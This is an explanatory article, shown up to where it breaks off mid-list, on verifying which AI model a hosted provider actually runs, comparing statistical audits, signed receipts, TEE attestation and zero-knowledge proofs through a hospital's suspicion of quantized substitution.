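# Verifying which AI model is running: who must trust whom in hosted, local, TEE-backed and zero-knowledge deployments

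## What has to be trusted when a model's identity is checked

Model identity verification means establishing which AI model produced a given answer. The problem arises because most organisations that use large language models do not run them. They send a prompt to a provider's computers over an API (application programming interface), name the model they want, and receive text. The customer ordinarily takes the provider's word that the named model produced the text. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have built several kinds of evidence that could replace the provider's word, but each still requires the customer to trust somebody, such as the holder of a key or the maker of a chip.

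Suppose a hospital pays a provider to run a named open-weight model with 70 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. The hospital tested the 16-bit model on its own discharge summaries before approving the service. Some months later the summaries look slightly worse, and the IT department suspects that the provider now runs an 8-bit version.

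### Why a provider would substitute, and why the API does not prevent it

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Seventy billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each and 70 GB at one byte each. The 8-bit weights therefore fit on one 80 GB data-centre GPU, while the 16-bit weights need at least two. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways a provider can save resources, including using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, skipping layers, and reusing a cached answer to a similar earlier request. Song argues that none of these shows in the visible text at low rates of substitution. Model substitution means serving a different model, or a compressed or altered version, under the name the customer paid for.

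Model substitution does happen, at least at the disreputable end of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprinting test, which compares answers to probe questions with those of known models. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. This failure rate does not carry over to the hospital's provider, which may be far more reputable. But reputable providers also openly sell the same model at several precisions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of commercial endpoints that offered the same model at different declared precisions, Llama 3.3 70B among them, and could distinguish their text to varying degrees. The endpoints in each pair also came from different providers, so precision may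 not be the cause.

The API exchange doesn't establish which model is running. The hospital's request names a model, and the provider's software writes a name into the reply, but it would write the same name whichever weights were loaded. The generated text does depend on the weights, but the model usually chooses its words partly at random, so almost any single summary could have come from either version. Statistical audits, which pool many answers, do better. The encrypted connection authenticates the provider's server but not the neural network running behind it. *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* (Coslett, 2026) makes the same point about AI deployments in general, which authenticate files, credentials and software agents but leave open which neural network is computing. This gap is real, though Coslett has an interest in it because his company has patents pending in this field.

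*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary between customer and provider. The customer sends data across it and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) it used. If the hospital buys through a reseller, there are two such boundaries, and an honest provider does not protect the hospital from a dishonest reseller.

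### Four claims about identity

When the hospital asks whether it is getting the right model, it could be asking about any of four claims:

- This file is the published model.
- This server loaded that file.
- This response came from it.
- This is the same model as last month.

The provider may have an exact copy of the published file on disk but convert the weights to 8 bits when loading them. Or it may load the right file on the server it shows to inspectors but route overflow traffic to a cheaper machine at busy hours. In either case, the discharge summary may have come from weights that the inspectors never checked.

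Whether the model stays the same over time is independent of the rest. If the provider has run the 8-bit version since the contract began, the hospital has received the same model every month, but never the one it paid for. Every response can also come from the file the server has loaded, even if the provider replaces that file in the spring.

A fixed model name does not guarantee a fixed backend configuration either. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI documents as identifying the backend configuration behind a response. Every name returned more than one value across the 69,600 responses. The most stable name was a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, the kind of name that researchers and auditors treat as frozen. It returned 37 values,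 and the most common one appeared in only 18.8 percent of its responses.

The experiment shows that a customer cannot use the field to confirm that the weights have not changed. It is not evidence that OpenAI changed them, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field depends on, and a change of hardware or serving software could alter it. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that this can happen without anyone cheating, since providers routinely update system prompts, safety filters and serving software.

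### What counts as the same model

Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions for deciding when one model derives from another, counts a copy as identical to the original only if it is byte-equivalent. That definition would not support a provider that answered the complaint by saying its 8-bit version is the model. A quantized version is a mechanical transformation of its parent, and a fine-tune, made by training the published weights further, is a direct descendant, so both are related to the original but not identical to it. Models that share a family name may not even be related. Cisco treats the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as unrelated because neither set of weights comes from the other.

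Zhou and colleagues define sameness by behaviour instead. Their condition for what they call service integrity, leaving aside a second clause about correct billing, is

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ in the workload.}$$

Here $M^*(x)$ is the distribution of outputs that the contracted model would give to request $x$, $S(x)$ is the distribution that the service gives, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The 8-bit version passes if $\epsilon$ is large enough, but a byte-identical copy could fail if the provider ran it under a different hidden system prompt.

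The byte-level definition is safer for the hospital because the hospital approved a particular set of weights based on its own tests. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact it was run on. In his experiments, quantized models still passed refusal tests and multiple-choice bias tests, but roughly a quarter of their answers to open questions contained unprompted stereotypes. That fraction hardly changed between compression levels, and Ferrara treats the claim that more compression means more bias as uncertain. His results therefore support retesting the compressed version more than they support assuming it is worse. He also found that nominal precision labels understated the actual compression by a factor of three to 14 in the cases he examined, so an "8-bit" label also needs checking.

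### Hashes, signatures, commitments, attestations and proofs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. If the developer publishes the hash of the 16-bit weights, the hospital can confirm that a file it has downloaded is the published model. But it cannot hash a file on somebody else's server, and if the provider reports a hash, the hospital has to trust that report. A hash also doesn't show how similar two models are, because the 8-bit version's hash differs from the original's as much as an unrelated model's hash does.

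The holder of a private key can use it to put a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message. The signature does not guarantee that the message is true. A provider could sign a receipt that ties one request and one response to a claimed model, and the hospital could produce it later in a dispute. But Song points out that the provider, who signs the receipt, is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

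A weight commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes one exact set of weights. Once the provider has published this value, the provider cannot pass off other weights as the committed ones. Developers of closed models can mix in secret randomness so that the value reveals nothing about the weights. If the model is open-weight and the commitment is a plain hash, the hospital can compute the hash from the public file and check that it matches. If the model is closed, the hospital has no file to check against, and the provider could have committed to the 8-bit weights from the start. In either case, the commitment does not show that anyone used those weights to answer a prompt.

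Attestation requires trust in hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded and signs the hashes. This signed statement, the attestation, lets a customer conclude that a genuine chip started with particular code. That conclusion depends on the hardware root of trust, which consists of the key built into the chip and the chip maker's certificates for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that attestations could be forged if the private key leaked. The signed hashes may also leave out weights that the software loads afterwards, so the service's builders have to take extra steps to cover them.

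A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover demonstrate that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that, for model inference, these inputs can include the model's parameters. The hospital would check the proof against the weight commitment, its own prompt and the response it received, and would not need to trust a chip maker. Such proofs are slow to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) puts the proving time for its system in minutes, whereas a TEE can answer in under a second. A proof can also establish less than customers expect. In Song's design, it establishes that the provider holds a record of a computation that is consistent, within set tolerances, with the committed configuration, but not which GPU did the work.

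### The engine, the signing key and the customer environment

Three facts describe any deployment that offers such evidence: who runs the engine, who controls the signing key, and what lies inside the customer environment (the machines, software and networks the customer controls).

Checking a model's identity involves two engines. The inference engine is the hardware and software that run the model and produce the answer. The verification engine is the software that checks evidence about the model and reaches a verdict. Either one can run at a vendor, on the hospital's own machine or inside a TEE, and a phrase like "TEE-backed verification" can refer to either. Suppose the provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and puts only the checking software in a TEE. The attestation then shows which checking software ran. If that software only reads a model name from the provider's log, attestation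 from a genuine chip is evidence that the name was copied faithfully, but the name is still the provider's unproven claim.

The opposite problem arises when the model runs in a properly attested TEE but the hospital sees only a green tick on the provider's website. The evidence may be sound, but the hospital has to trust the provider to have checked it. The hospital can avoid this by running the checker on its own machine. An ordinary computer can check a signature in well under a second, whereas bringing the inference engine in-house means buying GPUs. The hospital must still trust the checker's supplier and the source of the expected values.

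Whoever controls the signing key can make statements that others will accept. If the key is on the provider's ordinary server, the provider can sign any model name. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger arrangement, in which an attestation ties the key to the code inside the TEE. As long as the TEE is not compromised, the operator cannot use that key to sign answers from another program.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI did not expose TEE-bounded inference through their APIs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference.

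### The roles in remote attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a vocabulary for the parties involved. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles below. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital, assuming the provider runs the model in a TEE.

| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
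|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The provider's server |
| Verifier (or appraiser) | Compares the evidence with expected values and issues a result | Whoever runs the verification engine |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | Whoever publishes the hashes of the approved code and weights |

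One organisation may hold several of these roles. The hospital can be its own verifier, which Birkholz and colleagues expressly allow. If the provider runs both the attester and the verifier and also supplies the reference values, it is checking itself, even if every message has the prescribed form.

Many relying parties will delegate the checking anyway, because evidence can be complex and it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to appraise it, according to a 2026 draft listed among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. A hospital that delegates must also trust the verifier. In practice, it stores the verifier's public key, or that of an authority that certifies the verifier, and accepts results that carry a matching signature.

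### Residual trust, and whose trust it is

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Evidence bears on trustworthiness. Residual trust is what the relying party must still assume is honest or unbroken after every check has passed. With a signed receipt, the hospital still assumes that the provider told the truth. With an attested server, it assumes that the chip maker's keys and firmware are sound, that nobody has found a way around the isolation, and that the reference values describe the right code and weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, it no longer has to trust the chip, but it still relies on the cryptographic assumptions, the proof-checking software and the origin of the commitment.

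The list of what must be trusted also depends on who is checking the model. Suppose the hospital drops the provider, downloads the published 16-bit weights, checks their hash and runs them on its own servers. To satisfy itself about which model is running, it now needs to trust little beyond its staff and the software they installed. Birkholz and colleagues similarly allow that devices on one's own premises may deserve trust that other people's devices do not.

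Suppose a summary then omits a drug allergy, a patient is harmed, and the health regulator asks which model wrote it. The hospital controls the server, the logs and any key that signed them, and it had the same reason as the provider to switch to 8 bits, which would save 70 GB of memory. The regulator would have to trust the hospital as the hospital once had to trust the provider, even if the hospital's administrator had computed a hash of the model. To avoid relying on that trust, the regulator needs evidence signed with a key that the hospital does not control, or a proof that anyone can check. *NanoZK* rates its own proofs as auditable by third parties, TEEs as partly auditable because they rely on remote attestation, and a plain API as not auditable. Although this is a developer's assessment of its own system, the ordering is consistent with what an outsider has to assume in each case.

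## A hosted model with no evidence but its answers

In the usual commercial arrangement, the provider runs the inference engine, holds any signing key and returns only text. The hospital can run its own verification engine, but it can check only the answers to its prompts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that such checks mostly fail to catch a provider that is trying to hide a substitution. They report that tests on text need many queries and still miss subtle substitutions, and that tests on the model's output probabilities fail in production, where the same computation doesn't always give the same numbers. They recommend TEEs instead.

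The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. This works badly even when the provider is honest, because an 8-bit copy of a model gives the same name as the 16-bit original. The provider can also write a system prompt that tells the model how to answer. Stronger checks compare the service with something the hospital already trusts.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The hospital's model is open-weight, so the hospital or an auditor it hires can rent GPUs for a day, run the published 16-bit weights and use them as a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the comparison as a two-sample test. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the API several times each, sends the same prompts to the reference copy, and asks whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution. The most effective tests they found use a quantity called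 the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,r)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two API answers to a prompt, $r$ and $r'$ are two reference answers to it, and $k$ scores how similar two strings are. If the API and the reference run the same model, an API answer resembles a reference answer as much as it resembles another API answer, and the terms cancel. If the models differ, answers from the same model tend to resemble each other more, and the result is positive. Because samples are finite, the estimate is rarely exactly zero even for identical models, so the auditor needs a threshold. Auditors usually set it by shuffling the labels "API" and "reference" many times and seeing how large the estimate gets by chance.

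With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, of 77.4 percent across a range of distortions. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released.

Quantization, a watermark, extra fine-tuning or a hidden system prompt can all shift the distribution, and the hospital cannot determine from the test which of them happened. The result is therefore not a count of cheats, though it is often read as one.

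### A test that resembles ordinary traffic

A provider that receives the same prompt ten times can reasonably suspect a test. Many providers already cache recent prompts to save computation, which makes repeats easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one API answer per prompt.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the API and $m$ answers from the reference copy, then scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model. At each position in the text, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the token that actually appeared. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. To compute it, the auditor needs the reference model's internal values but only text from the API.

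The auditor then works out where the API's score $s$ falls among the reference scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_j < s\} + U \cdot \#\{j : s_j = s\}\Big)$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 reference answers and ties with none, $r$ is 0.37. If the API runs the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference answers, so over many prompts the values of $r$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute picks tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, the values bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, adds up the squared gaps between the observed values and an even spread. The auditor rejects the claim that the models match if a total this large would arise by chance less than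 5 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on quantized models, models with a hidden jailbreaking prompt, fine-tuned models and completely different models. With the same number of API calls, the test had more power than MMD in every setting, and it also beat the simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Much of the evidence on quantization comes from a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model. Rounding to 4 bits degrades a model more than rounding to 8, so detecting it doesn't show that the test would work in the hospital's case.

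Because the test needs one answer per prompt and works on natural prompts, the hospital could in principle run it on discharge summaries it has already received, provided it knows the sampling settings. The provider could not treat audit requests differently from real ones because they would be the same requests.

### Small differences and diluted ones

Subtle substitutions take many queries to detect. Suppose that, after a certain prompt, the 16-bit model begins its answer with "Patient" 62 percent of the time and the 8-bit model does so 58 percent of the time. The auditor needs about 1,200 answers from each model for that gap of four percentage points to reach two standard errors. Real tests do better by pooling many prompts and tokens, but they also need more answers the closer the substitute is to the original.

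A provider can also serve the real model most of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a mixture, which in the notation used earlier for the contracted model $M^*$ and the service $S$ is

$$S(x) = (1 - q(x))\,M^*(x) + q(x)\,A(x)$$

where $A(x)$ is the substitute's distribution of answers to request $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability that the provider routes that request to the substitute. If $q$ is 0.1 for every request, the gap in the example shrinks from four points to 0.4. The number of answers needed grows with the square of that reduction, so 1,200 becomes 120,000. The same scaling applies to MMD, since replacing a fraction $q$ of the answers multiplies the discrepancy by $q$. The provider saves less money when it cheats less, of course. But a provider that needs the cheaper model only at busy hours may be content with a tenth of the traffic.

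This dilution also affects the rank-based test. In the experiments on 4-bit Gemma, it still outperformed the other two tests as the share of substituted answers varied, which means it needs fewer queries than they do.

### Benchmark scores, and providers that recognise them

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. The auditor sends the questions to the API, marks the replies, and compares the score with the reference copy's score or a published one. The score is easy to understand and measures whether the answers are right, which customers care about. But it is weak evidence of the model's identity, because different models can get similar scores.

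*Real Money, Fake Models*, the audit of unofficial resellers described earlier, found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini gave answers that matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It then tested Qwen2.5-7B on its own. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93 percent against 44.61 for the official GPT-4o-mini. The version used has 198 questions, so the difference is only three or four questions, and an auditor who tested only on GPQA would have seen nothing wrong. The gap was much clearer on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 percent against 14.44 for GPT-4o-mini.

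Public benchmarks are also easy to recognise. The provider can keep a list of the questions and send them to the genuine model. In the formula above, this means setting $q(x)$ to zero for those prompts and to any value for the rest. Asking more benchmark questions will not reveal the substitution, because the genuine model answers all of them. The same method defeats a distribution test that uses a known set of prompts.

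Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the auditor changes over time. If the service looks unchanged on the public probes but different on the private ones, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones. The auditor would also have to vary accounts, locations and patterns of use, because a provider can recognise auditors as well as their questions. Even so, they don't expect probing to prove which model is running if the provider knows or can infer the auditor's methods.

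### Log probabilities and nondeterministic inference

Text leaves out much of the evidence about which model produced it, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step and the text records only the token picked. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the top few tokens. The auditor can send a prompt, ask for a single token, and compare the reported log probabilities with the reference copy's for the same prompt. If computers did exact arithmetic, one mismatch would prove that something differed.

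Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPU software usually keeps running totals at higher precision, which reduces these discrepancies but doesn't eliminate them, and the remaining ones pass through dozens of layers.

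The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A provider groups requests from many customers into batches, and the GPU may divide the work differently for a batch of four than for a batch of 40. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* cites work by He and colleagues that attributes some nondeterminism in hosted models to GPU routines whose results change as the batch size varies. The hospital may therefore send the same prompt to an honest provider's server twice and get slightly different log probabilities. Quantization also changes the log probabilities slightly, so an auditor who allows enough tolerance to avoid accusing honest providers may also accept the 8-bit version. This is the problem behind Cai and colleagues' negative result.

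*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) partly addresses this by averaging repeated log probability readings. If the noise in separate readings is independent, averaging 100 of them cuts the noise to a tenth, while a consistent shift stays the same size. The method can detect very small changes in a model despite the nondeterminism, and it is cheap enough to run continuously because it requests one token at a time.

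The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tracking compares an API with its own past and is meant to detect any systematic change, including new GPUs or a new version of the inference software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* doesn't try to distinguish these causes. Tracking suits the hospital's question about whether this is the same model as last month. It is harder to tell whether it is the published 16-bit model, because the reference copy probably runs on different hardware and software from the provider's. That difference can produce a consistent shift of its own, which averaging doesn't remove. Richer internal values would allow a tighter comparison, but the provider would have to agree to return them.

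### What audits of resellers have caught

The hospital can still run a statistical audit without anyone's permission. It needs only an account and some money for queries, and doesn't have to persuade the provider to install special chips or publish a commitment. The large substitutions that would harm the hospital most are also the easiest to detect.

The reseller audit partly supports this reply. *Real Money, Fake Models* checked its methods on six test endpoints whose true models were known. Three served the models they claimed to serve. The other three served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model as its reasoning model.

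| Method | Requests per endpoint | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (LLMmap) | 100 | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 600 | 4.67% | 18.67% |

The percentages are shares of repeated decisions on those six endpoints. The error rates are respectable for a method that needs no cooperation, but none of the three substitutions was a quantized copy of the claimed model, and the distribution test still missed them nearly a fifth of the time. Fingerprinting does better here because it chooses from a list of known models. That also makes it poorly suited to the hospital's complaint, since Zhu and colleagues cite the Berkeley study as showing that fingerprinting fails to detect quantized substitutes.

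The 24 live endpoints came from three resellers that each offered eight models. Model Equality Testing rejected 11 endpoints when the auditors used AIME questions and 16 when they used GPQA questions. One endpoint failed on AIME but passed on GPQA. Passing on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a reseller is honest.

Four of the 11 endpoints that failed fingerprinting matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which does not suggest a reseller saving money. Some of these matches may be errors by the fingerprinting tool, or a reseller may have sent several model names to one backend for convenience. The GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4 are much harder to explain innocently.

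Gemini 2.5 Flash is the case closest to the hospital's own work. Through Google's official API, it answered 83.82 percent of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam-style questions. Through each of the three resellers, accuracy was about 37 percent. But fingerprinting identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, and the distribution test on AIME questions found no difference. The auditors could not determine the cause. A hospital using one of these resellers would have good reason to leave, but it still would not know which model had been answering.

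The summer 2024 result for Llama endpoints is probably a better guide to mainstream hosting than the results for these resellers, but it is two years old and the market has changed a lot since then.

### Version strings from the provider

The provider could help by stating which configuration produced each answer. OpenAI tried this with its `system_fingerprint` field, but the field was unstable. Ristea and Mavroudis kept the prompt, random seed, temperature, account and network address fixed, so the variation they saw under each model name came from OpenAI's side.

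Only two pairs of model names shared fingerprint values, and each pair consisted of a general name and a dated snapshot of the same model. GPT-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with its August 2024 snapshot, and GPT-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 with its April 2025 snapshot. These overlaps therefore don't suggest that different models were running behind one fingerprint. OpenAI documents that it sends requests for the general GPT-4o name to the August snapshot, so the fingerprint field carries some information about routing. However, OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

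### What the hospital still has to assume

Suppose the hospital runs the rank-based test on 1,000 summaries in March and the provider passes. The hospital then has evidence about March, but it must still assume that the provider did not mix in substituted answers in numbers too small for the test to detect, and that it does not switch to the 8-bit weights in April. Testing every month reduces how much the hospital must assume, but it also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, an honest provider has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one of 12 independent monthly tests. The hospital therefore needs either a stricter threshold, which misses more substitutions, or a second round of testing before it accuses the provider.

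The hospital must also assume that its reference copy is correct. If the auditor's software loads the weights at 8 bits by mistake, a provider that cheats by serving 8-bit weights will pass, and an honest one may fail. The sampling settings and the template applied to each prompt must also match the provider's. A provider may add a system prompt for legitimate reasons, and *AgentProv* (2026) warns that such prompts can distort the text enough for a test to wrongly flag an honest provider for substitution. It also points out that when a model calls a software tool, many serving systems discard the text and return only the structured call, so a text-based test has nothing to examine.

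Auditors can't run their own reference copy of a closed model, so the reseller audit used the developers' official APIs as the reference. This method can show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, but it assumes the developer's own service is genuine.

The hospital would also find it hard to convince a regulator with this evidence, because the provider didn't sign the answers and the hospital could have edited them. If the regulator repeats the audit, it will test the model the provider is running by then, which may not be the one the hospital tested.

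## A hosted model with signed responses

If the provider signs its answers, the hospital can no longer edit them unnoticed before showing them to a regulator. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to add signatures to existing APIs. Most of these APIs use JSON, a structured text format, for requests and responses, and AEX adds one field to the JSON and leaves the rest unchanged. Guan calls the signed content of that field an attestation, but it requires no special hardware, so it is a receipt rather than a hardware attestation.

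### One request through AEX

The hospital sends a doctor's notes, names the 16-bit model and asks for a receipt. It can include a nonce, a random number used only once. It can also mark the receipt as required. A server that cannot supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

Both sides compute a hash of the request. The same JSON content can appear with different spacing or field order, so their software first rewrites it in a standard form. The hospital chooses which fields the hash covers:

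- the whole request;
- everything except named fields, such as a tracking number that a gateway may add;
- only the fields on a list, in which case the hash also records which of them were absent, so that nobody can add one unnoticed.

The hospital should make sure the request hash covers the field naming the model. Otherwise a reseller could change the name on the way to the provider and the hash would still match.

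When the answer is complete, the signer also hashes the response and signs the two hashes together. If someone then changes a drug dose in the summary, the response hash no longer matches. The request hash won't match if someone attaches the receipt to a different request. Because the request hash also covers the nonce, it won't match if someone reuses an old answer to the same question.

Many services stream an answer in chunks as the model writes it. AEX links the chunks in a chain of hashes. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain is

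$$h_0 = H(r \,\|\, e), \qquad h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, C_i)\big)$$

where $H$ is SHA-256, $\|$ joins two strings, and $C_i$ is chunk number $i$. The value $r$ is the hash of the request the hospital sent, and $e$ is the hash of the request the provider finally executed. The two are equal if nobody changed the request on the way. After $n$ chunks the signer signs $h_n$, which would differ if anyone had dropped, added, altered or reordered a chunk.

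The signer can also sign intermediate values as checkpoints. If the connection fails after 30 chunks and the last checkpoint was at chunk 25, the hospital knows that the first 25 are genuine and that the end of the summary is missing.

### Gateways that change the request or the answer

A gateway is a server that passes requests and responses between customer and provider. It may legitimately change them, for example by adding a safety instruction or removing a patient's name. With a simple signature, the hospital could not tell such a change from tampering.

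In AEX, a trusted gateway signs a statement linking the hash of the request it received to the hash of the request it sent on. The final receipt contains all these statements, and they must form an unbroken chain from the hospital's request to the executed one. Similarly, the provider signs the hash of its original answer, and the gateway signs a statement linking that hash to the hash of the version it delivers.

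The hospital may never see the original answer, and Guan notes that the chain does not show whether a change was reasonable. Checkpoints are also unavailable once a gateway rewrites the answer, because a signature on the first 25 original chunks does not verify the rewritten ones.

### What the client checks

The hospital's software recomputes the hashes from the request it sent and the response it received. It then fetches the signer's public key from a standard web address and checks the signature along with any gateway statements. It also needs its own list of trusted signers, since anyone can publish a key.

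In Guan's prototype, these checks took a median of only 0.5 milliseconds for a simple response and 1.5 milliseconds in the slowest of five scenarios. All 100 measured runs passed. However, the runs were on a single machine and used a simulator in place of the language model, so they don't show how AEX would perform at a real provider.

### What a signature adds to the provider's word

The provider can still sign a false model name, and every check will pass. Guan says that AEX does not prove which weights the provider used or whether the provider added a hidden prompt.

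The signature does make the false statement harder to deny. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a similar signature and argues that it gives the customer lasting evidence of a false claim the provider could otherwise deny. The hospital must still discover the substitution some other way, perhaps through a statistical audit or a former employee of the provider. It can then use the signed response to show that the provider claimed to be running the 16-bit model.

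When a summary omits a drug allergy, the regulator can also use the receipt to check that the hospital has not altered the summary and that the notes it gives the regulator are the ones it sent. If those notes include the allergy, the hospital did not cause the error by leaving it out of them.

This evidence is only as specific as the model name in the receipt. If the receipt says "Llama 70B", the provider can argue that the name covers both precisions. Flores recommends a separate identifier for each fixed set of weights.

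The evidence can also lose its value later. In Flores's design, a provider that reports a signing key as stolen invalidates every signature ever made with it, because a thief could backdate new ones. An outsider can't tell whether the key was really stolen or the provider made a false report to disown its signatures. Flores advises customers who may need the evidence later to keep the result of the original signature check and the list of keys used for it.

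Signatures protect more directly against a dishonest reseller. Flores considers a router that takes payment for model X but serves the cheaper model Y. The router cannot forge a signature from X's provider. It can pass on the signed response from Y, but that response names Y. It can also remove the signature, but the missing signature is a warning if X's provider has publicly declared that it signs every response. This works if the hospital decides in advance whose signature to expect and rejects any other, even if valid. Signatures do not stop X's provider from running different weights under the name X.

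### Provider, gateway or TEE as the signer

Guan allows the provider, a gateway or a TEE to sign.

| Signer | What the signer can observe | Whom the hospital must trust about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The whole serving system | The provider |
| Gateway | The requests and responses that pass through it | The gateway's operator and the provider behind it |
| TEE | The code and data inside the TEE | The chip maker and whoever checked the code, plus the provider if the model runs outside the TEE |

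A gateway run by an independent company can confirm that the hospital has not edited its records. But the gateway copies the model's name from the provider's reply, so its signature adds no evidence about the weights beyond the provider's claim. If the hospital runs the gateway, the signature can't prove to the regulator that the records are unedited, because the hospital holds the key and could sign edited records.

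A TEE can keep the signing key out of the operator's reach if it generates the key internally. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies a receipt signed with such a key. Software in the TEE signs hashes of the model files, the request, the response and the hardware's attestation document. Tsyrulnikov warns that the model hash does not by itself prove that the software loaded or ran those files. Somebody has to examine the attested code and confirm that it hashes the weights it uses.

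The current version of AIR covers only the CPU, on AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. Its receipts may not serve as evidence that a GPU was running in its protected mode. A 70-billion-parameter model would normally run on GPUs, so the hospital would need separate evidence about them.

### IETF drafts that tie a key to a model

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes giving each deployment of a model its own signing key. The provider signs a record that contains the deployment's public key, the model's name and the hash of its weights. The matching private key then signs each answer together with the weight hash. The provider keeps a root key for years in a hardware security module (a device built to protect keys) and uses it to certify keys for each model family. The family keys last months and sign the deployment records, while the deployment keys last days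 to weeks.

This makes the provider's claim much more precise, because the hospital can compare the hash in each receipt with the published 16-bit file's hash. But the provider signs every record in the chain, so the hash is still only the provider's claim about what it ran. Sharif's deployment record can include hardware attestation, which could supply evidence from another party.

The proposals by Flores, Tsyrulnikov and Sharif are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. None is a standard, and each is valid for at most six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's March version had an expiry date of 2 October 2026. Tsyrulnikov's July version expires on 6 January 2027, and Flores's August version on 8 February 2027.

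### Committing before the challenge

A customer who wants to test the provider's claim needs evidence from the computation itself. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the provider returns a value derived from the model's internal state when a verifier asks for it. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that the provider can serve customers from a cheaper model and run the claimed model only to answer the verifier. In Liu's protocol, the provider must commit to internal values from each response before it learns which ones the customer will check.

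The values come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The SAE is public, and so is the layer of the model that it reads. The protocol has four steps:

1. For each token position, the provider records the 32 most active features and their values. It hashes this record together with the position, the model's name and hashes of the prompt and response.
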